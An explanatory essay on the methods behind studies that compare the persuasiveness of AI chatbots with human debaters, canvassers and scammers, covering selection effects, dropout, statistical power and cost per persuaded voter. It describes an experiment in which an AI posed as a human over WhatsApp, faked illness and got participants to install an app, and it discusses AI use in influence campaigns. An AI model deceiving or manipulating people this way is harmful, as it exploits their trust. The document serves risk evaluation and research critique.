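Models don't follow word limits exactly, so the team reset the target each day:

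daily target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length the team wants, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the sample already collected. If the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 halfway through, the new target is (51 − 28.5) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

Under these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points. Both versions kept people talking for about the same number of turns (6.5 and 6.4), so longer conversations don't explain the gap. But the constrained AI made far fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across human and AI groups, the number of claims closely tracked the effect on attitudes. That fits the idea that the AI's advantage comes from supplying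 more information, though the team didn't vary the number of claims separately from speed and length.

The constrained AI tied with the strongest human group. Its effect was about 9.7 points, roughly 5 points more than the random laypeople achieved in the first experiment, so even a slow and brief AI seems more persuasive than an ordinary online worker. Which version belongs in an evaluation depends on its purpose. A slowed AI is the right comparison for testing whether the AI chooses better words than a debater. An estimate of harm should use the AI at full speed, because nobody running a real influence campaign would slow it down.

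### Donations

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children after the conversation. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, served as human persuaders. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve.

People who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more than people who talked to a canvasser, and the AI's effect on giving was more than three times as large as the canvassers' effect. In an earlier version of the paper, the difference was 10.8 pence. Either difference is large for a ten-minute chat, although giving away a small bonus is easier than setting up the monthly payment a canvasser might ask for on a doorstep.

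The team picked Claude Opus 4.6 because it had performed best in the attitude experiments. The donation experiment was a new test that measured a different outcome, so the winner's curse does not inflate its result. But it compared the best of several models with canvassers who had not been ranked in the same way. A firm's top few fundraisers might have done better.

### Separating talent from pay and practice

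The selected laypeople shifted attitudes by 2.5 points more than the random ones, but talent may not explain the whole difference. The selected group also earned twice the hourly rate, competed for prizes of up to £1,000, received about £8 per conversation for doing well relative to the AI, and had typically held 13 conversations in the tournament. The experiment can't separate the effects of talent, pay and practice. To measure the effect of selecting for talent, a team could give tournament entrants the same practice, then invite back a random group of them, whatever their scores, at the same pay.

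The selected laypeople's 7.2 points are still a fair estimate of what that group could do under those conditions, because the team measured them on new conversations after selecting them through the tournament. Their tournament scores could have been badly inflated by the winner's curse, since entrants averaged only about eight conversations each.

The AI also benefited from selection. Its information prompt came from earlier experiments on other people, so the choice doesn't bias the new result, but the AI had a tested method from the start. The debaters saw that method only during coaching, and the canvassers used their own. The debaters' vote on policies helped the humans, since every group then used the policies the debaters chose.

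The chat software probably favoured the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that such features may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers.

The team also looked for individual humans who could beat the AI. It made 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the returning debaters twice, and applied shrinkage. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 points below the AI. Without shrinkage, three estimates were significantly above the AI, compared with the 16 or so that the paper says chance would produce.

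This is good evidence that people who beat the AI are rare in these groups, but it doesn't rule out a few. The figure of 16 assumes that everyone is exactly as good as the AI, and since most people were worse, chance alone would produce fewer. Each estimate is also based on only about 13 conversations. If the results of single conversations vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, someone truly 4 points better than the AI would have less than a one-in-five chance of showing a significant lead. Shrinkage would also pull her estimate down towards her group's average. Finding such a person would require a second round of conversations with the most promising people.

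### The study's own gates

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could drop out at several points, and their assigned arm could have influenced drop-out at some of these. One was the wait for an available human, which the team checked separately and found harmless. The check matters because the published drop-out rates count only people who had already been matched, so they omit anyone who gave up in the queue.

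The engagement screener is probably a minor concern. It could bias the comparison between arms only if the team applied it to answers that the persuader could have influenced. The methods section doesn't give its timing, but the group's earlier *Levers* study used a writing screener before treatment and turned away anyone who failed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) borrowed a screener from the group's 2025 work. Participants wrote a few sentences about one thing they would change in the world, GPT-4 marked each answer as coherent or incoherent, and 56 people failed before random assignment. If the 2026 experiments also screened participants before treatment, as the group usually does, the screener can't have biased the comparison.

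Many participants returned for more conversations. The three attitude experiments collected 16,088 conversations from 4,055 people, about four each, with a different policy each time within an experiment. The software randomly assigned each conversation to an arm, so the comparison within each round is fair. Earlier partners could still affect who returned, and people who enjoy arguing with strangers probably contributed a disproportionate share of the data. The team's statistical model accounts for repeated answers from the same person and for how many conversations that person had already had. Because participants could return, the team did not ask them whether they thought their partner was human, since the question might have changed how they approached the next conversation.

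After matching, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left without giving a final answer. Dropout differed by arm only in the first two of the four experiments, where the AI and control arms kept more people. The AI's lead over humans stayed above zero when the team calculated Lee bounds, which trim the arm that kept more people, probably because the difference in dropout was small. By a rough calculation, if 96% finished with the AI and 94% with a human, and attitude changes had a standard deviation of 25 points, trimming would move the AI's average by about 1.3 points, much less than its smallest lead of 4.1.

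Screening participants by their initial opinion would have mattered more. A test that carried forward only people already leaning towards the policy would have found a much smaller AI advantage. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people whose starting agreement with the policy was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Of those who began opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different kinds of human persuader.

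In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back. At least ten months had passed since the conversation for half of those in the first two experiments, and typically about five months for those in the other two experiments. 2,782 people returned, so at least 31% of the participants in the attitude experiments were missing, many times the share lost on the day of the conversation. The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. The AI kept its advantage on attitudes, but the effect on donations was no longer detectable when people received a new £1 bonus. The team hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

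### A test against ordinary people with a bonus

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited Americans on Prolific and randomly assigned them to be persuaders or quiz takers, without auditions. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions, about general knowledge or events in the next two weeks, and could win money for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. For future events, which had no right answer yet, it used the answer suggested by the recent trend in place of the right one.

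The 50 best human persuaders each received £10, twice the basic fee. This was a real incentive, but most of the roughly 350 persuaders had little chance of winning it. None had the weeks of preparation that the debaters had.

Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was an AI and 59.9% of the time when it was a human, a difference of 7.6 points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). Because the direction of persuasion was random, someone who ignored the persuader would comply about half the time, so the AI raised compliance by about 17.5 points and the human by about 10. The AI led by 10.3 points when arguing for wrong answers and by 3.5 when arguing for right ones, which most people chose anyway.

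The AI's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each question after that, so a shorter quiz would have made the AI look better. In the AI arm, 91% of quiz takers recognised that their partner was an AI, but about half of those in the human arm also thought theirs was. Those in the human arm who believed they were talking to an AI complied about as often as the rest.

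A later experiment shows how much the result depends on the choice of model. Schoenegger and colleagues paired 374 new participants with DeepSeek v3. On the questions that both experiments used, compliance was 67.2% with Claude, 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans. Choosing DeepSeek instead of Claude would have cut the AI's lead over humans from 7.8 percentage points to 3.2. However, the later experiment had no human arm, so the comparison between DeepSeek and humans isn't randomized.

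Drop-out is harder to judge here than in the experiments with debaters. The paper's total of 1,242 people is exactly 354 human pairs, 354 people with an AI partner and 180 working alone, so it seems to cover those who remained rather than everyone who began. Human pairs are easily lost, because either person can end the session by leaving, but the paper has no table of how many people started in each arm. By a rough calculation that assumes compliance rates follow a bell curve, the lower Lee bound reaches zero only after trimming about 22% of the AI arm. That much trimming would be needed if, for example, 95% of people finished with an AI partner and 74% with a human one. This is a wide gap, but a long wait for human partners could produce it.

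Some pairs stayed in the study but didn't talk. At ten questions per pair, each persuasion arm could have had 3,540 conversations. The paper's language analysis covers 3,414 for Claude and 3,107 for humans, so about 4% of the AI conversations and 12% of the human ones are missing. If no persuasion took place in the missing conversations and those quiz takers complied half the time, compliance in the rest would be 68.2% for the AI and 61.3% for the humans, and the AI's lead would fall only from 7.6 points to 6.9. The larger figure is better for estimating real-world impact, because taking part reliably is one of the AI's advantages.

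### Fair selection on both sides

The safest way to choose persuaders, prompts and models is to rank them on one set of participants and test the chosen ones on another. The team should fix the list of persuaders, the model version and the wording of the prompt before the test begins. If it can recruit only one pool of participants, it can divide the pool at random, though the results from both parts will be less precise. The ranking should count everyone assigned to each persuader, including those who dropped out.

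Treating both sides alike is harder because some preparation suits only one side, such as paying debaters a bonus or testing a thousand prompts for an AI. A reasonable standard is to give each side the same facts about the topic, the same information about which tactics have worked and a similar chance to learn from practice. The team can also make participants assigned to an AI wait as long as those assigned to a human, so that different waiting times don't lead different people to drop out. If the team uses the best of several AIs, it should also select its human persuaders from a pool of candidates, and it should report how many candidates each side had and how much data it used to choose. Picking the top tenth of humans based on ten conversations each is much weaker selection than picking the best of a dozen prompts based on hundreds of conversations each.

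The number of human persuaders matters as well as the number of conversations. If canvassers' true abilities differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average for 19 of them has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of people, even with unlimited conversations. Treating the canvassers' 975 conversations as independent would therefore understate the uncertainty. Hackenburg and colleagues' statistical model allows for differences between persuaders.

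Evaluations should report results for average and best performers separately, using retest scores for the best. In the petition example, an AI with a 35% success rate is 13 percentage points better than the average human and 4 points better than the people selected in the first round, but 5 points worse than the gifted persuaders. The 13-point difference is the relevant one for an operation that wants to replace a room full of paid workers. An operation that needs to persuade a single official, and has months to find a gifted human persuader, would still do better with that person.

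## Reading a result that rests on few people at the last stage

A team learns little if only a handful of people reach the final request, however well it chose its persuaders. The texting study by Gressel and colleagues, in which participants complied with an AI 46% of the time and with a human 18% of the time, ended with 22 people. It covers a whole week of conversation, which few persuasion tests do, and other researchers already repeat its two percentages without giving the number of participants. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, presents them as "direct empirical evidence" that generative AI outperforms human operators.

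### A week of texting with two partners

Gressel and colleagues call the three stages of a romance-baiting scam the Hook (mass messages to strangers), the Line (building trust) and the Sinker (the push to invest). In the Sinker, scammers show the target invented gains, may let them withdraw a little, and then press them to invest much more. The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages and senior specialists took over for the third.

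The experiment simulated the Line and ended with a small request that stood in for the Sinker. The team recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and related networks. Four took part only in a pilot. Of the 32 who started the main study, 10 withdrew and 22 finished. Participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online. They agreed to text each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days, and didn't know that one partner was an AI.

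The human partners were people from the university who texted participants as part of their normal work, after six hours of training. For the AI partner, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the messages and GPT-4o summarised each day's chat. Other software split up long replies, added typos and delayed answers by a few minutes. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks. The AI pretended to be ill on the fourth day and mentioned helping a friend improve an app on the fifth. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

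Before learning that one partner was an AI, participants rated their trust in each on five-point scales. Overall trust was higher for the AI (p = 0.007). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in 1,000. The team made five comparisons, and two, on reliability and on trust online, were not significant. The overall result remains significant even after the crudest correction for five comparisons, which multiplies the p-value by five to give 0.035.

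### Ten people against four

For the app request, Gressel and colleagues give percentages but no counts. Four people out of 22 is 18.2%, and ten out of 22 is 45.45%, which someone probably rounded to 45.5% and then to 46%. The paper calls the AI's compliance rate significantly higher but doesn't name a statistical test.

Because each participant met both partners, the right test compares each person's two answers. Someone who installed both apps, or neither, gives no information about which partner was more persuasive. The exact paired test, also called the exact McNemar test, sets those people aside. It then asks how often fair coin tosses would split the others at least as unevenly as they did split. If n people complied with only one partner, and k of them complied with the less successful one, then

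p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The result depends on how many participants complied with both partners, which Gressel and colleagues don't report.

| Complied with both | AI only | Human only | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 |
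| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.180 | 0.118 |

If complying with one partner were unrelated to complying with the other, we would expect about 10 × 4 / 22 = 1.8 people to comply with both, and p would be around 0.11. Some people install whatever they are asked to, which would raise the overlap and lower p. Others may feel that one new app is enough, which would lower the overlap and raise p. Even the result in the top row is fragile, because p would have been 0.063 if one of those six people had refused the AI.

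The last column of the table uses the mid-p version of the test, which is less cautious than the exact version. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show that the exact test is stricter than it needs to be. With 10 to 30 pairs, it gave false positives less than 1% of the time on average in their calculations, against a limit of 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. One of their examples, a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, has the same seven-to-one split as the second row, and the mid-p version lowers its p-value from 0.070 to 0.039. By the mid-p test, the compliance result is significant if three or four people complied with both partners.

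So the evidence for a difference is borderline, and the size of the difference is very uncertain. If two people complied with both, a rough 95% interval for the gap is about zero to more than 50 points. One more published number would show which row is correct, but the released data don't include it. Gressel and colleagues shared only the material for a separate test of content filters, according to their *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (2026).

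### The ten who left

Almost a third of the people who started the week didn't finish it. The same 22 people produced both percentages, so the gap can't come from more credulous people staying with the AI than with the human. But drop-out can still distort the result. If a participant quits because her AI partner annoys her, the study loses someone who would probably have refused the AI's request.

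Gressel and colleagues say the withdrawals were unrelated to the study, but in their ethics section they attribute them to "time commitment or interest". The study required at least three and a half hours of texting over the week and paid only those who finished. It also consisted almost entirely of talking to the two partners, so it is hard to tell whether people who lost interest in the study had lost interest in the partners.

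The worst-case bounds on the gap are very wide. If all ten leavers would have complied only with the human, the totals become 10 of 32 for the AI and 14 of 32 for the human, a gap of −12.5 points. If all ten would have complied only with the AI, the totals are 20 and 4, a gap of +50 points. The lower extreme is unlikely, because even erasing the AI's lead would require at least six of the ten leavers to install the human's app and refuse the AI's, and at most four of the 22 finishers did that.

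Counting the people who left as having installed neither app gives end-to-end rates of 31% for the AI and 12.5% for the human, and shrinks the gap from 27 points to 19. The p-values in the table don't change, because the paired test excludes anyone who complied with neither partner.

### Other differences between the partners

The human partner suggested a puzzle game and the AI partner suggested a habit tracker, each with its own pretext. Every participant got this pairing, so the effect of the partner is mixed with the effect of the app. If people simply wanted a habit tracker more than a puzzle game, the results could look the same even if both partners were equally persuasive. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have been an easy way to separate the two explanations.

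Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI rather than the human. An estimate of real-world harm should include that difference, because an AI running a scam would also be available all day and restart conversations that had gone quiet. But the difference means the experiment can't show whether the AI wrote better messages or just exchanged more of them. Gressel and colleagues also don't report how many people played the human partners. If only a few did, one unengaging person could account for much of the human side's poor result.

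Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their staff differ from real scammers, who have months of practice and are often coerced by syndicates. They therefore call the staff's performance a conservative estimate of what a real syndicate can do. That is a reasonable claim about human scammers, but it weakens the case for the AI's advantage, because more skilful humans would have narrowed the gap. Real operators also already use AI. All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and its routine uses were polishing and translating messages and drafting replies. To measure what full automation would add, a study would need to compare an AI working alone with an experienced scammer who uses ChatGPT.

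The request was also easier to grant than a scammer's. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had some reason to think the app was safe. This probably raised compliance with both partners. Gressel and colleagues note that installing an app carries much lower stakes than investing money, and that their rates don't predict financial losses.

### What holds up

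The firmest finding, which doesn't need a human comparison, is that a system built on models from early 2025 passed as a person for a week with most of the 22 people who finished, and that about ten of the 22 installed an app at its request. Allowing only for sampling error, the installation rate among similar people could be anywhere from 27% to 65%. A few participants suspected an AI during the week. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, though some participants may have had stronger suspicions than they admitted.

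The trust result is also fairly good evidence that these participants felt closer to this AI than to these members of staff. Ratings contain more information than yes-or-no answers because all 22 people can show how much they preferred one partner, whereas the compliance test uses only the six to fourteen people who said yes to one partner and no to the other. The AI probably got more people to install its app, but it is unclear whether this was because it was more persuasive, and if so, by how much. The study also can't show whether an AI would do better than a professional scammer.

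### How many people the last stage needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a difference between 30% compliance with an AI and 20% with a human, in a test where each participant meets one persuader. It wants an 80% chance of getting a significant result at the usual 5% level. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. This gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 people per arm. They must all reach the last stage, so if 40% of people pass the gate, the team needs about 725 per arm at the start. If only 5% pass, it needs 5,800.

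Detecting a large difference takes far fewer people. *Influence of the patient-practitioner interaction context on acupuncture outcomes in functional dyspepsia* describes an acupuncture trial planned around expected improvement rates of 60% and 30%. The calculated sample size was only 40 patients per group, raised to 44 to allow for drop-out.

Comparing everyone assigned to each arm avoids the selection bias introduced at the gate, which a larger sample alone doesn't remove. If 40% pass in both arms, the end-to-end rates are 12% and 8%, and detecting that difference takes about 880 people per arm, a fifth more than the 725 needed when comparing only those who pass. If 50% pass in the AI arm and 40% in the human arm, the end-to-end rates are 15% and 8%, and about 320 people per arm are enough.

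If everyone meets both persuaders, a study would need about 300 people in total to detect a difference between 30% and 20% compliance, assuming that complying with one persuader is unrelated to complying with the other. It would need fewer if the same people tend to comply with both. The 22 people in the texting study are far too few to detect that difference.

Using the texting study's percentages to plan the next experiment would be a mistake. Its rates of 45% and 18% imply that about 42 people per arm are enough. But if the true rates are 30% and 20%, a study of that size has only a 19% chance of finding a significant difference.

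### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

Researchers who find a significant difference in a study with few people at the last stage will nearly always overestimate it. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) explains why. Only a large estimate can reach significance in a small study, so if the true effect is modest, the significant estimates are mostly ones inflated by chance. The winner's curse has much the same cause.

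They measure the problem with two quantities besides power, which is the chance of getting a significant result. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. If D is the true effect, s is the standard error and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then for a positive D:

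power = [1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)] + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

The second term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, so dividing it by the power gives the Type S error rate.

One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study reporting that women's voting preferences differed by 17 points depending on the stage of their menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Election polls rarely move much during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a study with that standard error would have 6% power. When such a study did find a significant result, it would point the wrong way 24% of the time, and the estimated difference would on average be 9.7 times the size of the true one.

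The same calculation for the texting study requires a guess at the AI's true lead. If that lead were 10 points, and the standard error with 22 people were about 13 points, the study would have a 12% chance of reaching significance. It would do so only if the observed lead exceeded about 25 points, and the significant leads would average around 32 points. The 27-point lead that Gressel and colleagues observed is about what one would expect if the true lead were much smaller and the study had reached significance by luck. It is also what one would expect if the true lead were 27 points, and the data are not enough to determine which is the case.

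The exaggeration shrinks as more people reach the last stage. This table assumes one persuader per participant, true compliance rates of 30% and 20%, and a gate that 40% of people pass.

| People per arm at the last stage | People per arm at the start | Power | Average size of significant gaps (true gap: 10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80 | 15% | 27 points |
| 42 | 105 | 19% | 24 points |
| 100 | 250 | 38% | 16 points |
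| 290 | 725 | 80% | 11 points |

Researchers disagree about how to use these calculations. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, admits that he wouldn't typically use them, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the original paper recommends making the calculations both before and after collecting data. The results of the calculations also depend heavily on the guessed true effect, so someone who wants to dismiss a study can always guess a small effect.

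The exaggeration also arises only when significance affects which results people see. If researchers publish every result and readers pay equal attention to each, small studies are noisy but right on average. Gressel and colleagues did report the trust scales that missed significance, and their interviews would have been worth publishing whatever the experiment found. However, the two compliance percentages are in the abstract, and *Synthetic Trust Attacks* probably would not have quoted them if they had been 27% and 23%. A staged evaluation gives researchers more chances to select in this way, because they can look for a difference at each gate and emphasise the largest.

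### Combining small studies

A meta-analysis pools the results of separate studies, which should average out the chance variation in each. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with humans, with 17,422 participants in total. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so it found no clear difference on average. This agrees with an older and broader review, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang), which covered 121 experiments with virtual assistants, robot journalists and other kinds of AI.

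Although the average difference is near zero, AI may be more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. By a rough calculation that treats the 12 estimates as equally precise, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between −0.23 and +0.27. This variation is unsurprising. One study measured quiz answers, and another measured how effective people thought a vaccination message was. Some studies used live conversations and others used a single text.

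Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the AI model, the format and the topic. None of these was significant alone. Together they seemed to explain 82% of the variation, but this analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise. At least one of its conclusions is odd: GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 models once the other factors are held constant. The three estimates for Claude come from only two studies, so we can't separate the model's effect from anything else unusual about those studies. The basic classification is also unsettled, since the paper counts five interactive comparisons in one place and four in another.

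There are also signs that the effects are exaggerated. In a standard check, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, mostly because of one small study with a very high estimate. Hölbling and colleagues think the estimate was high because the study's AI tailored arguments to each participant. They may be right, but the result would look the same if the small sample had inflated it.

Meta-analyses also select which studies to include. Eleven studies met the design requirements, but four were left out because their authors didn't supply the necessary figures. The inclusion criteria didn't address participant drop-out, so if several studies had compared only the people who finished, pooling them would have made a biased estimate more precise. The criteria did require separate groups of people for the AI and the human, which would have excluded the texting study.

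The pooled answer also changes with the list of studies. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies and 20,184 participants. Its average was almost the same, at 0.01, but it estimated that real differences accounted for 65% of the variation. The answer changed more in *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI system that carries out meta-analyses automatically. The system used 20 estimates from eight studies, five of them shared with the 2025 analysis, and found an advantage for AI of 0.14, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23.

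Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two estimates broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, but that tolerance is larger than either estimate, so "no difference" and "a clear advantage for AI" would count as agreement under it. The system missed two of the original seven studies and wrongly included one about which messages people prefer. Even where both analyses used the same results, their effect sizes correlated only moderately (0.69). With so few studies, decisions about which to include and how to convert each result matter as much as the data.

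For short text conversations with current models, the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are far better evidence than either average. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, and five of their 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. In the 2026 experiments, each kind of human persuader held roughly 1,000 conversations under nearly the same conditions. The AI outperformed the humans by 4.1 to 8.2 points, or a g of 0.16 to 0.33 if attitude changes have a standard deviation of about 25 points. Those conversations lasted only minutes, so they can't test what the texting study found about trust that builds up over a week.

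## Carrying results from volunteers to people who can ignore the message

In the experiments where AI out-persuaded debaters and fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, who had agreed to the conversation before it began. A voter who gets a campaign text hasn't agreed to a conversation and can delete the message. In most published counts from the 2026 American elections, around 1% to 2% of texted voters answered a chatbot. An experiment on people who have agreed to take part can measure how well the AI persuades them, but not how many of the voters who don't answer would read its messages.

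### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller separated these steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and only then can she accept or reject it. For any one person:

P(persuaded) = P(receives) × P(accepts | receives)

The product rule for gates applies here, and the first gate comes before the experiment. A paid study pushes P(receives) close to 1 and measures the second factor.

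Multiplying the acceptance rate from an experiment by the reception rate from the field gives an accurate estimate of persuasion only if the people who receive a message are as easy to persuade as everyone else. Zaller argued that they often aren't, because people who follow politics closely come across more messages and are better equipped to reject those that clash with their views.

Suppose half of voters are attentive, and 80% of them receive a message but only 5% of those accept it. Of the inattentive half, 20% receive it and 25% of those accept it. Multiplying the average reception rate (50%) by the average acceptance rate (15%) gives an estimate of 7.5% persuaded. The message actually persuades 4% of the attentive and 5% of the inattentive, or 4.5% overall. If the people who answer a message are the most open to it, multiplying the averages instead gives too low an estimate.

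### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate both steps. They began with two experiments on acceptance. In December 2024, they assigned 5,198 Americans from Prolific to one of four groups. One group watched an unrelated video, and another watched a teacher explain for three minutes why illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The other two chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy either openly as an AI or as "Nicole", a teacher from El Paso.

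On a five-point index of support for immigrants, the chatbot raised the average by 0.36 points relative to the unrelated video, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Among the 3,412 people who answered again five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points. Having the chatbot pose as a human made no detectable difference.

A third of the sample is missing from that follow-up. Drop-out was similar in the chatbot arms (34.7%) and the teacher's video arm (36%), so it is unlikely to explain the tie between them. It was lower in the unrelated-video arm (32.1%), which leaves slightly more doubt about how much of either effect lasted.

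The second experiment, in March 2025, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. Pooled across the issues, the share of people supporting the advertised position differed by 0.1 percentage points between the chatbot and advertisement groups, with a standard error of 1 point. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better (p = 0.018). They did clearly better on whether transgender people may use the toilets matching their gender, where they raised support by 9.8 points and the chatbot raised it by 6.0.

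The paper's combined sample of 10,417 includes the 5,150 people in the first experiment who answered immediately after the treatment, but excludes the 48 who had already left. The "human persuasion" in both experiments was a recording, so the experiments compare a chatbot with campaign material rather than with a person who can answer back.

### What it costs to get a conversation

For the reception step, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with an AI. The first reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot. The second offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 248 took the survey, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. The payment brought people to the survey, but most of them wrote nothing to the chatbot.

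The researchers then compared the cost of persuading one voter by each route. They assumed that each chatbot conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, which is roughly the average five-week result across three questions.

| Route | Cost of one exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
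| Chat through an unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat through a $1 Meta invitation | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The third column determines the result. Survey participants had to watch the video and pay attention, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of its effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, reasoning that real campaigns often achieve very little and that experts overrate persuasion. But they assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect, even though both were tested on the same kind of captive audience.

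If the advertisement keeps 14% of its survey effect, the experts' median, it costs about $7 per persuaded voter, a small fraction of the chatbot's cost. Even the cheapest chatbot route is cheaper than the advertisement only if the advertisement keeps less than 2.1% of its effect. If the chatbot also kept 14%, it would cost between $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and add that people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. The range of $48 to $74 is therefore better read as a lower limit for these models than as an estimate.

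The $53 figure is also weak because it treats anyone who wrote a single message as having had the full conversation, whereas the typical participant in the experiments wrote four messages. Counting only people who wrote at least twice raises the figure to about $73.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots are much harder to scale up than advertisements, but their own assumptions imply only a small difference. Of every 1,000 people who saw the paid invitation, about nine wrote at least twice. A 5-point effect on those nine would persuade about 0.44 voters per 1,000 people invited, compared with 0.5 per 1,000 viewers for the YouTube advertisement. If the advertisement's effect matched the experts' median estimate, it would persuade seven per 1,000, which would easily support the conclusion.

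This advertisement is probably also the source of a figure that has since circulated as if it came from a separate test. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature that *Science* ran in August, says that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The close match with 73 of 8,253 is probably not a coincidence. If so, the figure comes from two days in March 2025 and counts only people who wrote at least two messages, although more than three times as many had accepted the invitation.

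Newer models are more persuasive at the acceptance step. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested models from four companies in an experiment with 12,988 people in August 2025. The chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video, and every model beat the video. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, from 5 points to 7.5, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $32 and $49, which is still four to seven times the advertisement's cost at the experts' median. A more persuasive model also wouldn't, by itself, reach the 99% of people who saw an invitation and didn't start a real conversation.

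### Texting voters in 2026

Campaigns have since tried chatbots on people who had not volunteered for a study. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters as another way to make people "feel seen and listened to".

| Sender | Texts or people texted | Response |
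|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | over 1.1 million people | over 10,000 replied (0.9%) |
| Vector Political, several campaigns | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations |
| A midterm campaign | not stated | 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed |
| A campaign focused on Washington | about 71,000 texts | 2% replied, with 115 donations in all |

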